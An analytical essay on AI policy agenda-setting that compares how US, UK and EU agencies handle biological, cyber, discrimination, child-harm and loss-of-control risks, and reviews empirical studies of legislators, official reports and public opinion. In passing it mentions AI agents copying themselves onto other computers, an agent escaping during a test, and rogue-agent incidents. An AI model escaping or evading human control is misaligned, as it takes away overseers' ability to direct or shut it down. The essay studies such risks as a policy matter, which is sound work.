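An agency needs the means to carry out its mandate. The British political scientist Christopher Hood sorted those means into four basic resources. *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017), a short guide from the International Public Policy Association, defines nodality as government's position at the centre of information networks, authority as its legal power to command or forbid, treasure as its money or anything else it can exchange, and organisation as its own stock of people, skills, buildings and equipment.

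Page and McLean (2025) write in *Christopher Hood*, a memoir of his life and work, that Hood thought each resource could serve as a "detector", to find out what is happening, or as an "effector", to change it. To find out what is happening, an official worried about a dangerous AI model could ask developers to report problems voluntarily (nodality), order them to hand over their records (authority), pay researchers to look for faults (treasure) or have government scientists test the model (organisation). To change what happens, the same official could publish a warning, ban the model, pay for better safeguards or send government engineers to shut down copies on public computers.

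Hood wondered whether cataloguing government tools was any more useful than collecting stamps, and he expected his scheme to have limited practical use beyond making a complicated subject easier to follow. The scheme helps show what a particular agency lacks, though it does not explain why a government picks one tool over another.

### Advocates who start with the tool

Kingdon noticed that advocates often have a remedy first and then look for a problem to attach it to. Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons later studied such advocates in *Instrument constituencies and the supply side of policy innovation* (2014), which examines emissions trading, in which governments let firms buy and sell permits to pollute. They introduced the term "instrument constituency" for a network of academics, consultants, officials and businesses that develops and promotes one policy tool. Members expect the tool to benefit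 the public, but they also expect to "live off the instrument", as Voß and Simons put it, through jobs, contracts and research.

Members of a constituency share a tool rather than a problem, so they can attach it to whichever problem is current. *How Solutions Chase Problems* (Béland and Howlett, 2016) describes the campaign to replace state pensions with personal savings accounts. Chile's military government adopted the accounts in the early 1980s. The World Bank began promoting them in 1994, and José Piñera, a former Chilean minister, recommended them in countries as different as Kazakhstan and the United States. Advocates presented them as the answer to the cost of an ageing population, although many had supported them regardless of the state of a country's existing pensions. The International Labour Organization opposed the World Bank's plans. It belonged to a rival constituency for social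 insurance, in which workers' contributions earn them guaranteed benefits.

In *Instrument constituencies in the policy process*, Piross (2024) reviewed 17 case studies and found several more tools whose purpose had changed. Mexico, for example, began paying landowners to protect ecosystems as an environmental measure and later presented the payments as a way to reduce poverty. But Piross thinks much of the evidence is weak. A network that holds conferences and builds databases might be an instrument constituency, or it might be an ordinary group of experts who share a concern. Stronger evidence would show people knowingly moving their favourite tool to a new problem, but few studies have documented this. Piross also excluded a study of Italian administrative reform that found no instrument constituency, because it contained too little information about the relevant claims. Leaving it out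 biases the sample towards cases that fit the concept.

People who test AI models for dangerous abilities may be forming an instrument constituency. They work in government institutes, AI companies and specialist non-profit organisations, and have offered their tests as a response to biological weapons, cyberattacks, untrustworthy foreign models and loss of control. This may be because the tests are useful for all four. They would look more like people seeking problems to apply their tests to if they also prescribed tests for structural risks, where rivalry between companies or countries can cause harm even when a model passes every test.

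### Five risks and the agencies that claim them

The table below lists the main bodies with a claim to handle each risk. It leaves out many others, especially in the American states and the EU's 27 member countries.

| Risk | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | Tool they already had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | Health and agriculture departments; Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Home Office; police; Health and Safety Executive | National authorities that apply EU export controls | Registers, licences and inspections of dangerous materials |
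| Cyber misuse | FBI and federal prosecutors; Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | National Crime Agency; National Cyber Security Centre | National police forces and Europol; the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | Criminal charges; security warnings |
| Discrimination | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Equality and Human Rights Commission; data protection regulator | National equality bodies and data protection authorities | Complaints, investigations and lawsuits |
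| Consumer and child harm | Federal Trade Commission | Ofcom, the communications regulator; Competition and Markets Authority | European Commission; national regulators | Orders and fines under consumer and online-safety law |
| Loss of control | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | AI Security Institute | AI Office | None designed for it |

The European Commission's AI Office also has a claim to the first two risks when they come from the most capable general-purpose models.

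#### Biological and chemical misuse

Governments controlled dangerous materials long before chatbots became a concern. A 2002 bioterrorism law requires American laboratories to register with the health or agriculture department before they hold certain pathogens and toxins, and it lets officials inspect the laboratories. British laboratories have had to notify the Home Office of similar holdings since 2001, and the police can demand better security. The EU restricts exports of listed pathogens, chemicals and equipment, and its member states enforce the rules.

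Some newer measures extend these controls to synthetic DNA, which someone could order to help build a pathogen. In 2024 the White House used treasure by telling agencies to fund only researchers who bought synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. President Donald Trump ordered a revision of this policy the following year. The British government relied on nodality by publishing voluntary guidance.

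But these agencies control materials and the people who handle them. The power to inspect a laboratory's anthrax does not include the power to recall a chatbot that explains how to grow it. A mandate can also expire. In July 2023, Congress let the Department of Homeland Security's programme of security inspections at high-risk chemical plants lapse after more than 15 years.

#### Cyber misuse

Cyber misuse fits existing law better still. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 in the United States and the Computer Misuse Act of 1990 in Britain make unauthorised access a crime, and a 2013 EU directive requires every member state except Denmark to punish it. It makes little difference to a prosecutor whether the intruder wrote the code himself or asked an AI system for it. The American and British security agencies can also warn possible victims, but have few powers to make private companies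 follow their advice.

The fit is much worse when an AI agent breaks into a computer without being told to. To convict someone of the basic British hacking offence, prosecutors must prove that the person intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. The developer may not have intended the break-in, and a court cannot convict the agent because it is not a person. The computer's owner might sue for negligence, but a lawsuit comes after the harm and covers only that owner's losses.

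#### Discrimination

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has enforced federal law against job discrimination since 1965. It can investigate employers and take them to court, and the law has no exemption for decisions made by software. In April 2025, Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, the rule that allows workers to challenge a hiring test for its effects alone. The Commission then began closing complaints that rested only on that rule. Workers can still sue under the rule themselves, but the agency with the clearest mandate has largely stopped using the part of the law that best fits biased software.

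Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate suspected discrimination, and the country's data protection regulator can fine companies that misuse personal data. The EU's national authorities have comparable powers. The AI Act adds duties for the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, including software for recruitment and for judging whether people can repay loans. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a note for businesses, lawmakers justified the delay by saying that the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the duties were both late. Companies had also lobbied for more time, so the missing authorities may have been partly an excuse.

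Germany has given most AI supervision to existing agencies. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, will be the central supervisor, and the financial regulator BaFin will oversee AI in regulated financial services.

#### Harm to consumers and children

The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, a phrase broad enough to cover many chatbots. It can also demand information from a company without accusing it of breaking the law, and in September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies how they protected children who used their chatbots as companions. It can generally fine a company only for breaking an existing order or a specific rule, such as the one on children's data. In Britain, Ofcom can fine online services up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue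 for breaches of the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act covers some chatbots but not all, because Parliament wrote it mainly for services where users share material with one another.

On 2 December 2026 an EU ban took effect on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to a law firm's summary, William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), providers may not offer a system intended to produce this material. Nor may they offer one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without much modification, unless the system has adequate safeguards. The second rule covers what Stone would call an inadvertent cause, because no one has to prove that the company intended the material to be produced.

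National authorities and the AI Office will enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, however, the Commission used an older law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), it used the act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of apps that create fake nudes. These companies already had to answer to the Commission, and questioning them was easier than finding every maker of such an app.

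The Omnibus introduced this ban and postponed the duties for hiring software. EU agencies had a claim to each problem, so mandate fit alone can't explain the difference. The ban was perhaps easier to apply, because officials could enforce it without waiting for detailed technical standards.

#### Loss of control

No agency had the job of keeping AI systems under human control before governments created bodies to study AI. The American and British institutes, both founded in 2023, still depend on developers' cooperation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and technical standards but regulates nobody. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI test their models before and after release. The AI Security Institute, part of the British technology ministry, also tests models by agreement.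 Neither institute can compel a developer to provide a model, delay a release or fix a fault. Some lawmakers proposed in 2026 to give an agency the power to order a shutdown, which neither institute has.

The EU AI Office, by contrast, enforces a law written for AI. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission, which houses the office, could not fine them for another year. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

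Under the EU's AI Act, officials normally start by requesting documents. If the documents are not enough to judge whether a developer is complying, or if officials need to investigate a serious risk, they can evaluate the model themselves and demand technical access to it, including its source code. They can then tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or, in the most serious cases, withdraw or recall it from the European market. It is less clear how far this power covers a model that a company uses only on its own premises, where an agent might well escape during a test.

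The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

In Hood's terms, the AI Office has authority but not much organisation. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The British institute had more than a hundred technical staff in 2025, but it cannot compel anyone. A developer has some reason to cooperate with either, because the institute may find faults the developer's own staff missed and the AI Office can fine it. But a regulator with too few testers may have to rely on what companies tell it, and testers with no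 legal powers may be unable to act on alarming findings.

### From "safety" to "security" and "standards"

Both voluntary institutes had "safety" in their names until 2025. That February, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said it should concentrate on serious risks with security implications, and listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

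In June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said the centre would support American innovation. He told it to make voluntary agreements with companies, test for "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and assess foreign AI systems.

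The new names brought both institutes closer to established mandates. In Britain, "security" was already the job of the Home Office, the police and the defence ministry, which had money and political support. CAISI's parent organisation had worked on "standards" since 1901. The British government explicitly excluded bias from its institute's remit, so discrimination lost out in the change.

The work changed less than the names did, and Kyle had said it would not change. His institute later published tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves on to other computers, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. CAISI continued to test models for dangerous abilities, and in September it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The same kind of test was now used for national security and competition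 with China, as one would expect if the testers were an instrument constituency.

There are also simpler explanations. A new American administration disliked its predecessor's policy and wanted a different name on it. The British announcement came three days after US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and British ministers had reason to stay on good terms with Washington. Both explanations are compatible with the one about mandates, since a minister looking for a more acceptable name would naturally choose a word that powerful departments already used.

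### Do mandates follow from political will?

One objection to the argument above is that governments create new agencies when they want to. Congress established the Transportation Security Administration in November 2001, ten weeks after the September 11 attacks, and the Department of Homeland Security a year later. The British government set up its AI institute without passing a law, and the EU created the AI Office because it had no regulator for general-purpose models. On this view, a missing mandate mostly shows that politicians don't care enough about a problem to create one.

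The objection also applies to the mandates that do exist. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission owes its powers to the civil rights movement, and American controls on pathogens owe much to the fear of terrorism. If politicians now pay more attention to AI risks that fall under an existing agency, it may be because they and their voters have cared about those subjects for decades. May and colleagues accept part of this, writing that institutional arrangements embody past patterns of political conflict and agreement.

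The Homeland Security case supports the objection less than it first appears to. Politicians had the will to create a department, but they built it largely out of existing agencies. May and colleagues describe it as put together haphazardly by committees that each had their own concerns. Its officials concentrated on terrorism and neglected natural disasters, and its response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 exposed the mistake. New AI bodies have had a different problem. Britain created its institute quickly but gave it no legal powers, and the EU's AI Office could not fine anyone until two years after the AI Act came into force.

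Political opposition can also keep an agency from using its mandate, as Trump's order on disparate impact did, so a good fit doesn't guarantee action. A fairer test of whether fit matters would compare two risks that politicians care about equally, only one of which has an agency, and see which gets a response first. The difference would probably be greatest before a disaster, when few politicians will spend much effort creating an agency for a harm that hasn't happened. After a disaster, Congress can create one quickly, as it did with the Transportation Security Administration ten weeks after September 11.

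## What have studies of AI agenda-setting measured?

Nobody has yet compared two AI risks in that way. Researchers have mostly measured things that are easier to count, such as which emails legislators open and which words governments use when they write about AI. Several sort their material by frame, a way of presenting a subject that stresses some aspects and leaves out others. A frame is looser than a problem definition. For example, a senator who calls AI a race with China has framed it but hasn't said what is wrong or what would fix it.

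Much of the evidence is old for a fast-moving subject. Most of the American and German data on legislators and governments predate November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The American work also comes largely from one small group. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, wrote or co-wrote four of the studies below.

### What gets legislators interested

Schiff and Schiff tested whether stories or facts do more to interest legislators in AI. In late 2021, with a non-partisan AI think tank, they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator received one of six versions, chosen at random. Some versions told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was mistakenly arrested because of facial-recognition software. Others gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The control version gave only basic information about the think tank and a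 link to its website. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December. Legislators counted as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

The stories raised engagement by 30 percent over the control group, and the expert information did about as well. Emails about ethical and social effects worked as well as emails about the economy or competition with China, regardless of the legislator's party. Engagement was much higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet passed a law on AI.

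Stone would have expected the Williams story to do well, since it has an innocent victim and a police force to blame. But the experiment doesn't test her theory of causal stories, because it didn't vary who or what caused the harm. Other legislators instead read a story about China that had no such victim. A click is also a weak sign of interest, because it takes only a second and may come from an aide, and it doesn't show how anyone will vote. Still, the experiment studied legislators, whereas Adams studied students.

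At about the same time, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed the same population about its opinions for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They invited 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states responded, a rate of about 2 percent. The sample was fairly representative of state legislators, with slightly too many Republicans. However, an office that answers a survey about AI is probably more interested in AI than one that ignores it, and a good match on party and region doesn't correct for that.

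Jacobson and her colleagues combined the survey with four case studies of AI regulation enacted in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Both sources showed broad bipartisan support, even for types of regulation that might have divided the parties. They attribute this support to AI being too new for either party to have a settled position. Advocates kept the parties from settling on positions by relying on academics whom both sides trusted and by proposing flexible rules.

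Advocates also used what Jacobson and colleagues call subsystem shopping. A policy subsystem is the established circle of officials, committees and interest groups that deals with one subject, such as insurance or criminal justice. AI did not belong to any existing subsystem, so advocates could look for the one where they expected the least resistance. For example, a legislator worried about biased software might present the problem as one of fair insurance prices and avoid the argument about race and policing.

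This complicates the case for mandates, because attaching an AI risk to an existing agency provides inspectors and a budget to address it but may also bring in decades-old party quarrels. Jacobson and colleagues think this is part of what happened later: AI became tied to subjects already associated with one party or the other, lobbyists became better organised, and legislators who had agreed on mild measures disagreed about stronger ones. They present the bipartisan years as ending, so their findings should not be read as describing state politics in 2026.

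The case studies probably overstate how much the parties cooperated, even in the early period. The researchers chose from 19 enacted laws and concentrated on regulation because they considered it a harder test of cooperation than setting up a task force. But choosing only from enacted laws excluded any bill that died in a party fight.

### Ethics and economics in early AI policy

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, asked which problems and solutions the US federal government had in mind when it began to write AI policy. He recorded the problems, solutions, events and statistics mentioned in 63 strategic documents that the government published between 2016 and 2020.

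The documents referred to ethics remarkably often, perhaps more often than any earlier technology policy. But the events and statistics they cited were overwhelmingly about the economy and foreign competition, and so were most of their specific proposals, which called for more research funding, better access to data and more skilled workers. Privacy, transparency and trust received a fair amount of attention, though often on the ground that people would buy more AI if they trusted it. Fairness, inequality and human rights received less. Almost all the documents called for public participation, but when they gave details, they mostly named experts from industry and government.

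Schiff offers some tentative reasons. Officials may have thought that engineers could fix privacy, whereas reducing inequality would have required changes that many Americans oppose. Agency staff may also have interpreted general statements about ethics through their usual norms and tools. This second explanation is close to the argument about mandates, but Schiff inferred it from the documents and did not observe the staff at work. He says that the explanations are incomplete and need testing by other methods.

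In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) next examined whether politicians follow the public's interest in AI. He collected about 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019 and compared them with 1,477 messages about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used keywords to identify messages about innovation, ethics or international competition, and a message could fall under more than one of these topics.

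The table shows how much more Congress tweeted about a subject in weeks when the number of public messages or newspaper articles about it was one standard deviation higher. The standard deviation measures how much the weekly numbers vary. The p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong by chance if none existed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Subject | More congressional tweets when the public was active | p-value | More congressional tweets when the *Times* was active | p-value |
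|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22.4% | 0.003 | 13.1% | 0.024 |
| Innovation | 20.2% | 0.015 | 18.0% | 0.012 |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 0.149 | 13.6% | 0.079 |
| Competition | 3.7% | 0.733 | 3.7% | 0.736 |

These figures compare messages from the same week, so they can't show whose attention changed first. Schiff therefore ran a second analysis that used each group's messages to predict the other groups' messages over the following weeks. The public's messages explained about 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and Congress had no comparable effect on the public. He again found a relationship for AI in general and for innovation, but not for ethics or competition.

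Schiff had thought that politicians might listen to the public especially on ethics, and concluded that they did not. The evidence is less decisive, because although the estimate for ethics is smaller than the one for innovation, both are so uncertain that the difference could easily be chance. The effects are also small in absolute terms, since the 22.4 percent amounts to about one and a half extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress. People who tweet with #AI also do not represent the public well. Many of them probably work in technology, which may be why they wrote about innovation nearly four times as often as ethics.

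Schiff warns that something else, such as a dramatic event, could have influenced both groups. The ethics category is also too broad for comparing AI risks. It includes safety along with racial bias, inequality and human rights, so worries about losing control of AI and about hiring software would fall in the same category. He notes that a separate "AI safety" frame became popular only after the period his data cover.

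He did observe a rapid change in what members of Congress discussed. In three years, the share of their AI tweets that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half, and the share on international competition rose from almost nothing to about a quarter. Frames that rise this quickly may fall as quickly, so the 2019 ranking of frames is a poor guide to the current one.

Researchers coded 1,035 statements about AI from two leading German newspapers, the federal parliament and a government consultation, covering the two years around the government's 2018 national AI strategy. They recorded which policy area each speaker connected with AI and which policy tool the speaker wanted to use. Technology, business and education ranked high in all the sources, but speakers disagreed much more about tools. Those in parliament mostly talked about investment, information and education, while those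 in the newspapers mostly talked about regulation and industry self-regulation.

After the government adopted its strategy, regulation became more prominent in both the press and parliament, so the two debates grew somewhat more alike. This is consistent with a common agenda forming, but two years is a short time, and the EU's AI Act has since settled many of the questions about regulation. One coder assigned the categories and another checked them, so there is no measure of how often two independent coders would have agreed. The categories were those that political scientists use for ordinary policy, such as labour, health and civil rights, so they do not show whether German politicians distinguished accidents from misuse.

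### Which risks official reports mention

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) do compare risks in *Regulating AI*, which analyses reports by committees that American states had set up to study AI. They found such committees in 31 states, 18 of which had published a report. Vermont's report dates from 2020, and nearly all the others date from 2023 to 2025. By then, states had become the main source of American AI legislation. They had enacted more than 131 AI laws by 2024, up from one in 2016.

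Migineishvili and colleagues matched every risk in the reports to the categories of the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that draws on 65 research documents about AI risks. They could then compare how many reports and how many research documents mentioned each category. The table gives a selection of the results.

| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
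|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% | 50% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 41% | 16% |
| Competitive pressure between developers or countries | 19% | 5% |
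| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 48% | 0% |

(The text of the study gives 13 percent for cyberattacks and weapons. The table's 16 percent must be closer, since three reports out of 18 is 16.7 percent and no whole number of reports makes 13.)

None of the committees' reports mentioned AI that pursues its own goals, although even a brief mention would have counted. If the committees had mentioned it as often as the researchers did, it would have appeared in eight or nine reports, so the difference is unlikely to be an accident of the small sample. The committees also described risks in much less depth than benefits. On a scale that gave each report up to two points per subject, the benefits of AI in government services scored 30 out of a possible 36 and the risks scored 21. None of the reports mentioned any risk to agriculture.

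The comparison is still uneven, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. The catalogue's documents were included because they classify AI risks, so they list many of them. A state committee may have been told to find out whether chatbots could shorten the queue at a government office. Ten of the 18 aimed, among other things, to improve government operations, and the shortest report was five pages long. A committee with that task might leave out the risk of machines rebelling even if every member worried about it.

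The committees' sources may have mattered too. New Jersey's report stressed the need to include underserved communities, but of the 35 outsiders who informed its committee, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. This mix of sources could help explain the attention to benefits. It explains the silence about loss of control less well, because several of the largest AI companies have talked about that risk for years.

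Governments in Africa show a similar preference for near-term risks. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also read the national AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union. They rated each document by hand for its tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety.

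Every strategy heavily emphasized development. Nigeria connected AI with its ambition to become a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wanted to be the continent's AI hub. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, was quoted in 2026 as saying, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". Attention to safety varied much more. Nigeria's and Morocco's strategies scored high, while six other countries' strategies scored low.

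When governments did discuss risks, they usually meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity or lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little about what they call structural safety. Their term is broader than structural risk as defined earlier, since it covers AI systems that pursue harmful goals as well as the concentration of power and dependence on foreign technology. They suggest that governments neglect structural safety in favor of problems like disinformation and bias because those fit existing rules and have identifiable victims who put pressure on politicians. Deepfakes also embarrass politicians personally, which probably draws more attention to them.

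This is the most direct statement of the mandate argument in any of the AI studies, but Iluobe and Selvan did not test it. They didn't record whether a country had a regulator for each risk, or whether a speech named a victim. They rated a small, mixed set of texts by judgment and didn't report checking whether other readers would give the same ratings. They also wrote the essay to persuade African governments to take AI safety more seriously. Their point about dependence suggests another explanation. Few of the most advanced AI systems come from Africa, so an African minister worried about losing control of one could do little about how its makers trained it.

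In Sweden, most public concern about long-term AI risks came from people outside politics. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, found that 74 of the 318 newspaper opinion pieces that mentioned AI up to October 2023 were actually about it. They classed 11 of the 74 as mainly about long-term risks, meaning hypothetical or existential ones, and 31 as mainly about concrete, short-term risks. The other 32 made no central argument about risk.

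Politicians and campaigning organisations wrote none of the 11 pieces, and most of the politicians' pieces did not argue about risk. Academics wrote eight of the 11. None of these was by a computer scientist, and four were by the same mathematician. With so few pieces, one frequent contributor can make a concern look more widespread than it is. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics owned the subject and politicians did not, which fits Gusfield's idea of ownership. But Swedish politicians may have left AI to the EU, which was writing its AI Act at the time, and an opinion page wouldn't show what they said in Brussels.

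### What the public believes

Surveys of the public have concentrated on jobs and prices. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who they thought would win and lose from AI. They used latent class analysis to group people with similar patterns of answers. A significant portion of the public saw AI as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers' skills. These beliefs predicted support for policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt, and they already followed party lines.

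Borwein and colleagues call these beliefs causal, but they are not causal stories in Stone's sense. A woman who thinks AI will lower wages has a belief about its effects, but the survey's question about winners and losers doesn't show whether she blames her employer, the developer, the government or nobody. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI*, a related pair of surveys of 1,100 local politicians and 5,510 of their constituents in Canada, found systematic differences between the two groups' beliefs. Officials' priorities therefore shouldn't be inferred from a poll of voters.

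In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) investigated why politicians haven't made AI a bigger issue when so many people are worried about it. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024, and registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later. Respondents knew little about AI and automation, were pessimistic about jobs, and wanted the government to act. Some of them then read competing political narratives about the economic effects of these technologies. The researchers measured respondents' opinions and whether they signed petitions on Change.org.

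The narratives moved people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less likely to take part in political action. They also reduced support for the more extreme petitions. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians may have had good reason not to raise the subject. This is surprising because problem-definition theory generally predicts that a political story will bring people into a conflict. Signing a petition is better evidence than answering a survey question, although it is still far from voting. However, the narratives were about the economy, and one about a dangerous machine or a negligent company might have had the opposite effect.

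The description of AI as a minor issue is now out of date, at least in the United States. More recent polling by Blue Rose Research found that voters considered AI a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. The experiment measured how people react to a narrative, so the polling doesn't refute it, but voters in 2026 have already heard a good deal about AI and might react differently from respondents in 2024. The midterm elections of November 2026 offer a separate test of how much the issue matters.

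Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested an objection raised by some AI researchers, that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. In three experiments published in 2025, with about 10,800 participants in total, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which worried participants more than catastrophe did throughout.

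This is good evidence that concerns about present harms and catastrophic risks don't crowd each other out in people's minds, but much weaker evidence about governments. A survey respondent can say she is very worried about both bias and extinction without giving up either, while a legislative committee with six hearings left in the year has to choose which to cover. Researchers would need to look at committee calendars to find out whether catastrophic risks take time away from present harms or draw the attention of politicians who then deal with both.

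### Comparisons still to make

These studies show fairly well how politicians talked about AI in general before ChatGPT and what some voters thought about it afterwards. They explain much less about why officials choose one AI risk over another. The state reports and the African documents come closest, but they record what governments wrote, which may not match what they did. For example, a report can mention discrimination repeatedly without leading to an investigation, and an intelligence agency can work on AI weapons for years without publishing anything about it.

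None of the studies separates the effect of a causal story from the effect of a mandate. Fraud and weapons both involve a deliberate wrongdoer, so Stone's theory predicts that both would appear often in the state reports, yet fraud appeared in eight and the category that includes weapons in only three. State prosecutors routinely handle fraud, whereas responsibility for weapons of mass destruction lies mostly with the federal government, which favours the mandate explanation. But familiarity would also explain the numbers, since constituents complain about fraud and few of them have encountered terrorists who use AI.

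A researcher could learn more from the existing data by scoring each risk in the MIT catalogue on whether it has an identifiable culprit and on whether a state agency has the power to deal with it. She would score the risks without knowing how often the reports mention them, then check which score better predicts the mentions. Many risks, such as fraud, would score high on both, so the comparison would depend on the risks that score high on only one, and 18 reports may not be enough to show which score predicts better.

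An experiment would be more convincing. Schiff and Schiff have shown that researchers can reach many legislators by email at little cost. A new version could independently vary the explanation of the harm, as suggested earlier for improving on Adams's study, and whether a state agency already had the authority to act, keeping everything else the same. The researchers could then measure how each feature affects interest, though they would still be using clicks as the measure.

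Studies cover change over time just as poorly. Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes a plan to survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months, because no existing dataset tracks these beliefs. None of the studies of officials described here measured the same officials' priorities before and after the incidents of 2026. For now, the evidence on why governments took up some AI risks and not others comes mainly from their individual decisions.

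## Why did some AI risks gain government attention and others not?

One way to use those decisions is to compare how far several AI problems got in the same laws. Seven problems cover most of what governments have argued about: biological and chemical misuse, cyber misuse, discrimination, sexual deepfakes and harm to children, data centres' use of power and land, job loss, and loss of control.

Government attention can mean anything from a sentence in a strategy document to a prosecution, so this section compares problems on the scale below, which has four rising steps. A problem's traction is the highest step it has reached.

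1. Mention: an official document treats the problem as something government should deal with.
2. Named category: a law, or a code made under one, lists the problem.
3. Binding duty: somebody has to do something about the problem and breaks the law by not doing it.
4. Enforcement: an official investigates, fines or prosecutes somebody over the problem, or refuses them permission to go ahead.

A law that predates AI counts once an official has applied it to AI. The cut-off is the end of June 2026, just before companies began to disclose the rogue-agent incidents, but the account of data centres continues to that year's elections. A measure's place on the scale does not depend on how much good it does, so a requirement to publish a document ranks as high as a ban.

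### Two lists in the EU's AI Act

Lawmakers wrote discrimination into the AI Act before loss of control. The legal scholar Boine, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026), attributes this to the stories circulating when they wrote each part. The European Commission began planning the law around 2020, after several years of news reports about software that treated people unfairly. Amazon had built a hiring tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The Dutch tax authority, relying on software, had wrongly accused thousands of families, most of them with dual nationality, of cheating on childcare benefits. Boine thinks the Act's high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit, education, policing and asylum, read like a list of these scandals.

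Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, before the law had passed. Legislators wanted evidence about the harm general-purpose systems might do, but little existed. According to Boine, they turned to AI safety researchers, who had followed OpenAI for years and feared it would eventually build systems as capable as people. Many of these researchers believed that a model's abilities, and therefore its dangers, grow with the computing power used to train it. The final Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks, test the model and report serious incidents.

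Boine points out that some harmful products are covered by neither list. A 14-year-old boy killed himself after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot persona on Character.AI. Companion chatbots run on fairly small models, well below the threshold for systemic risk, and giving teenagers emotional support is not on the list of high-risk uses.

The Act left most of the detail about systemic risk to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Developers should also consider a longer list of risks,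 but need not always assess them. These include discrimination, child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, and risks to the environment and economic security. An early draft required every signatory to assess large-scale discrimination, but the drafters later moved it to the longer list.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act another way. Biological misuse, cyber misuse and loss of control had therefore all reached the third step in Europe by August 2025.

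### What the American measures cover

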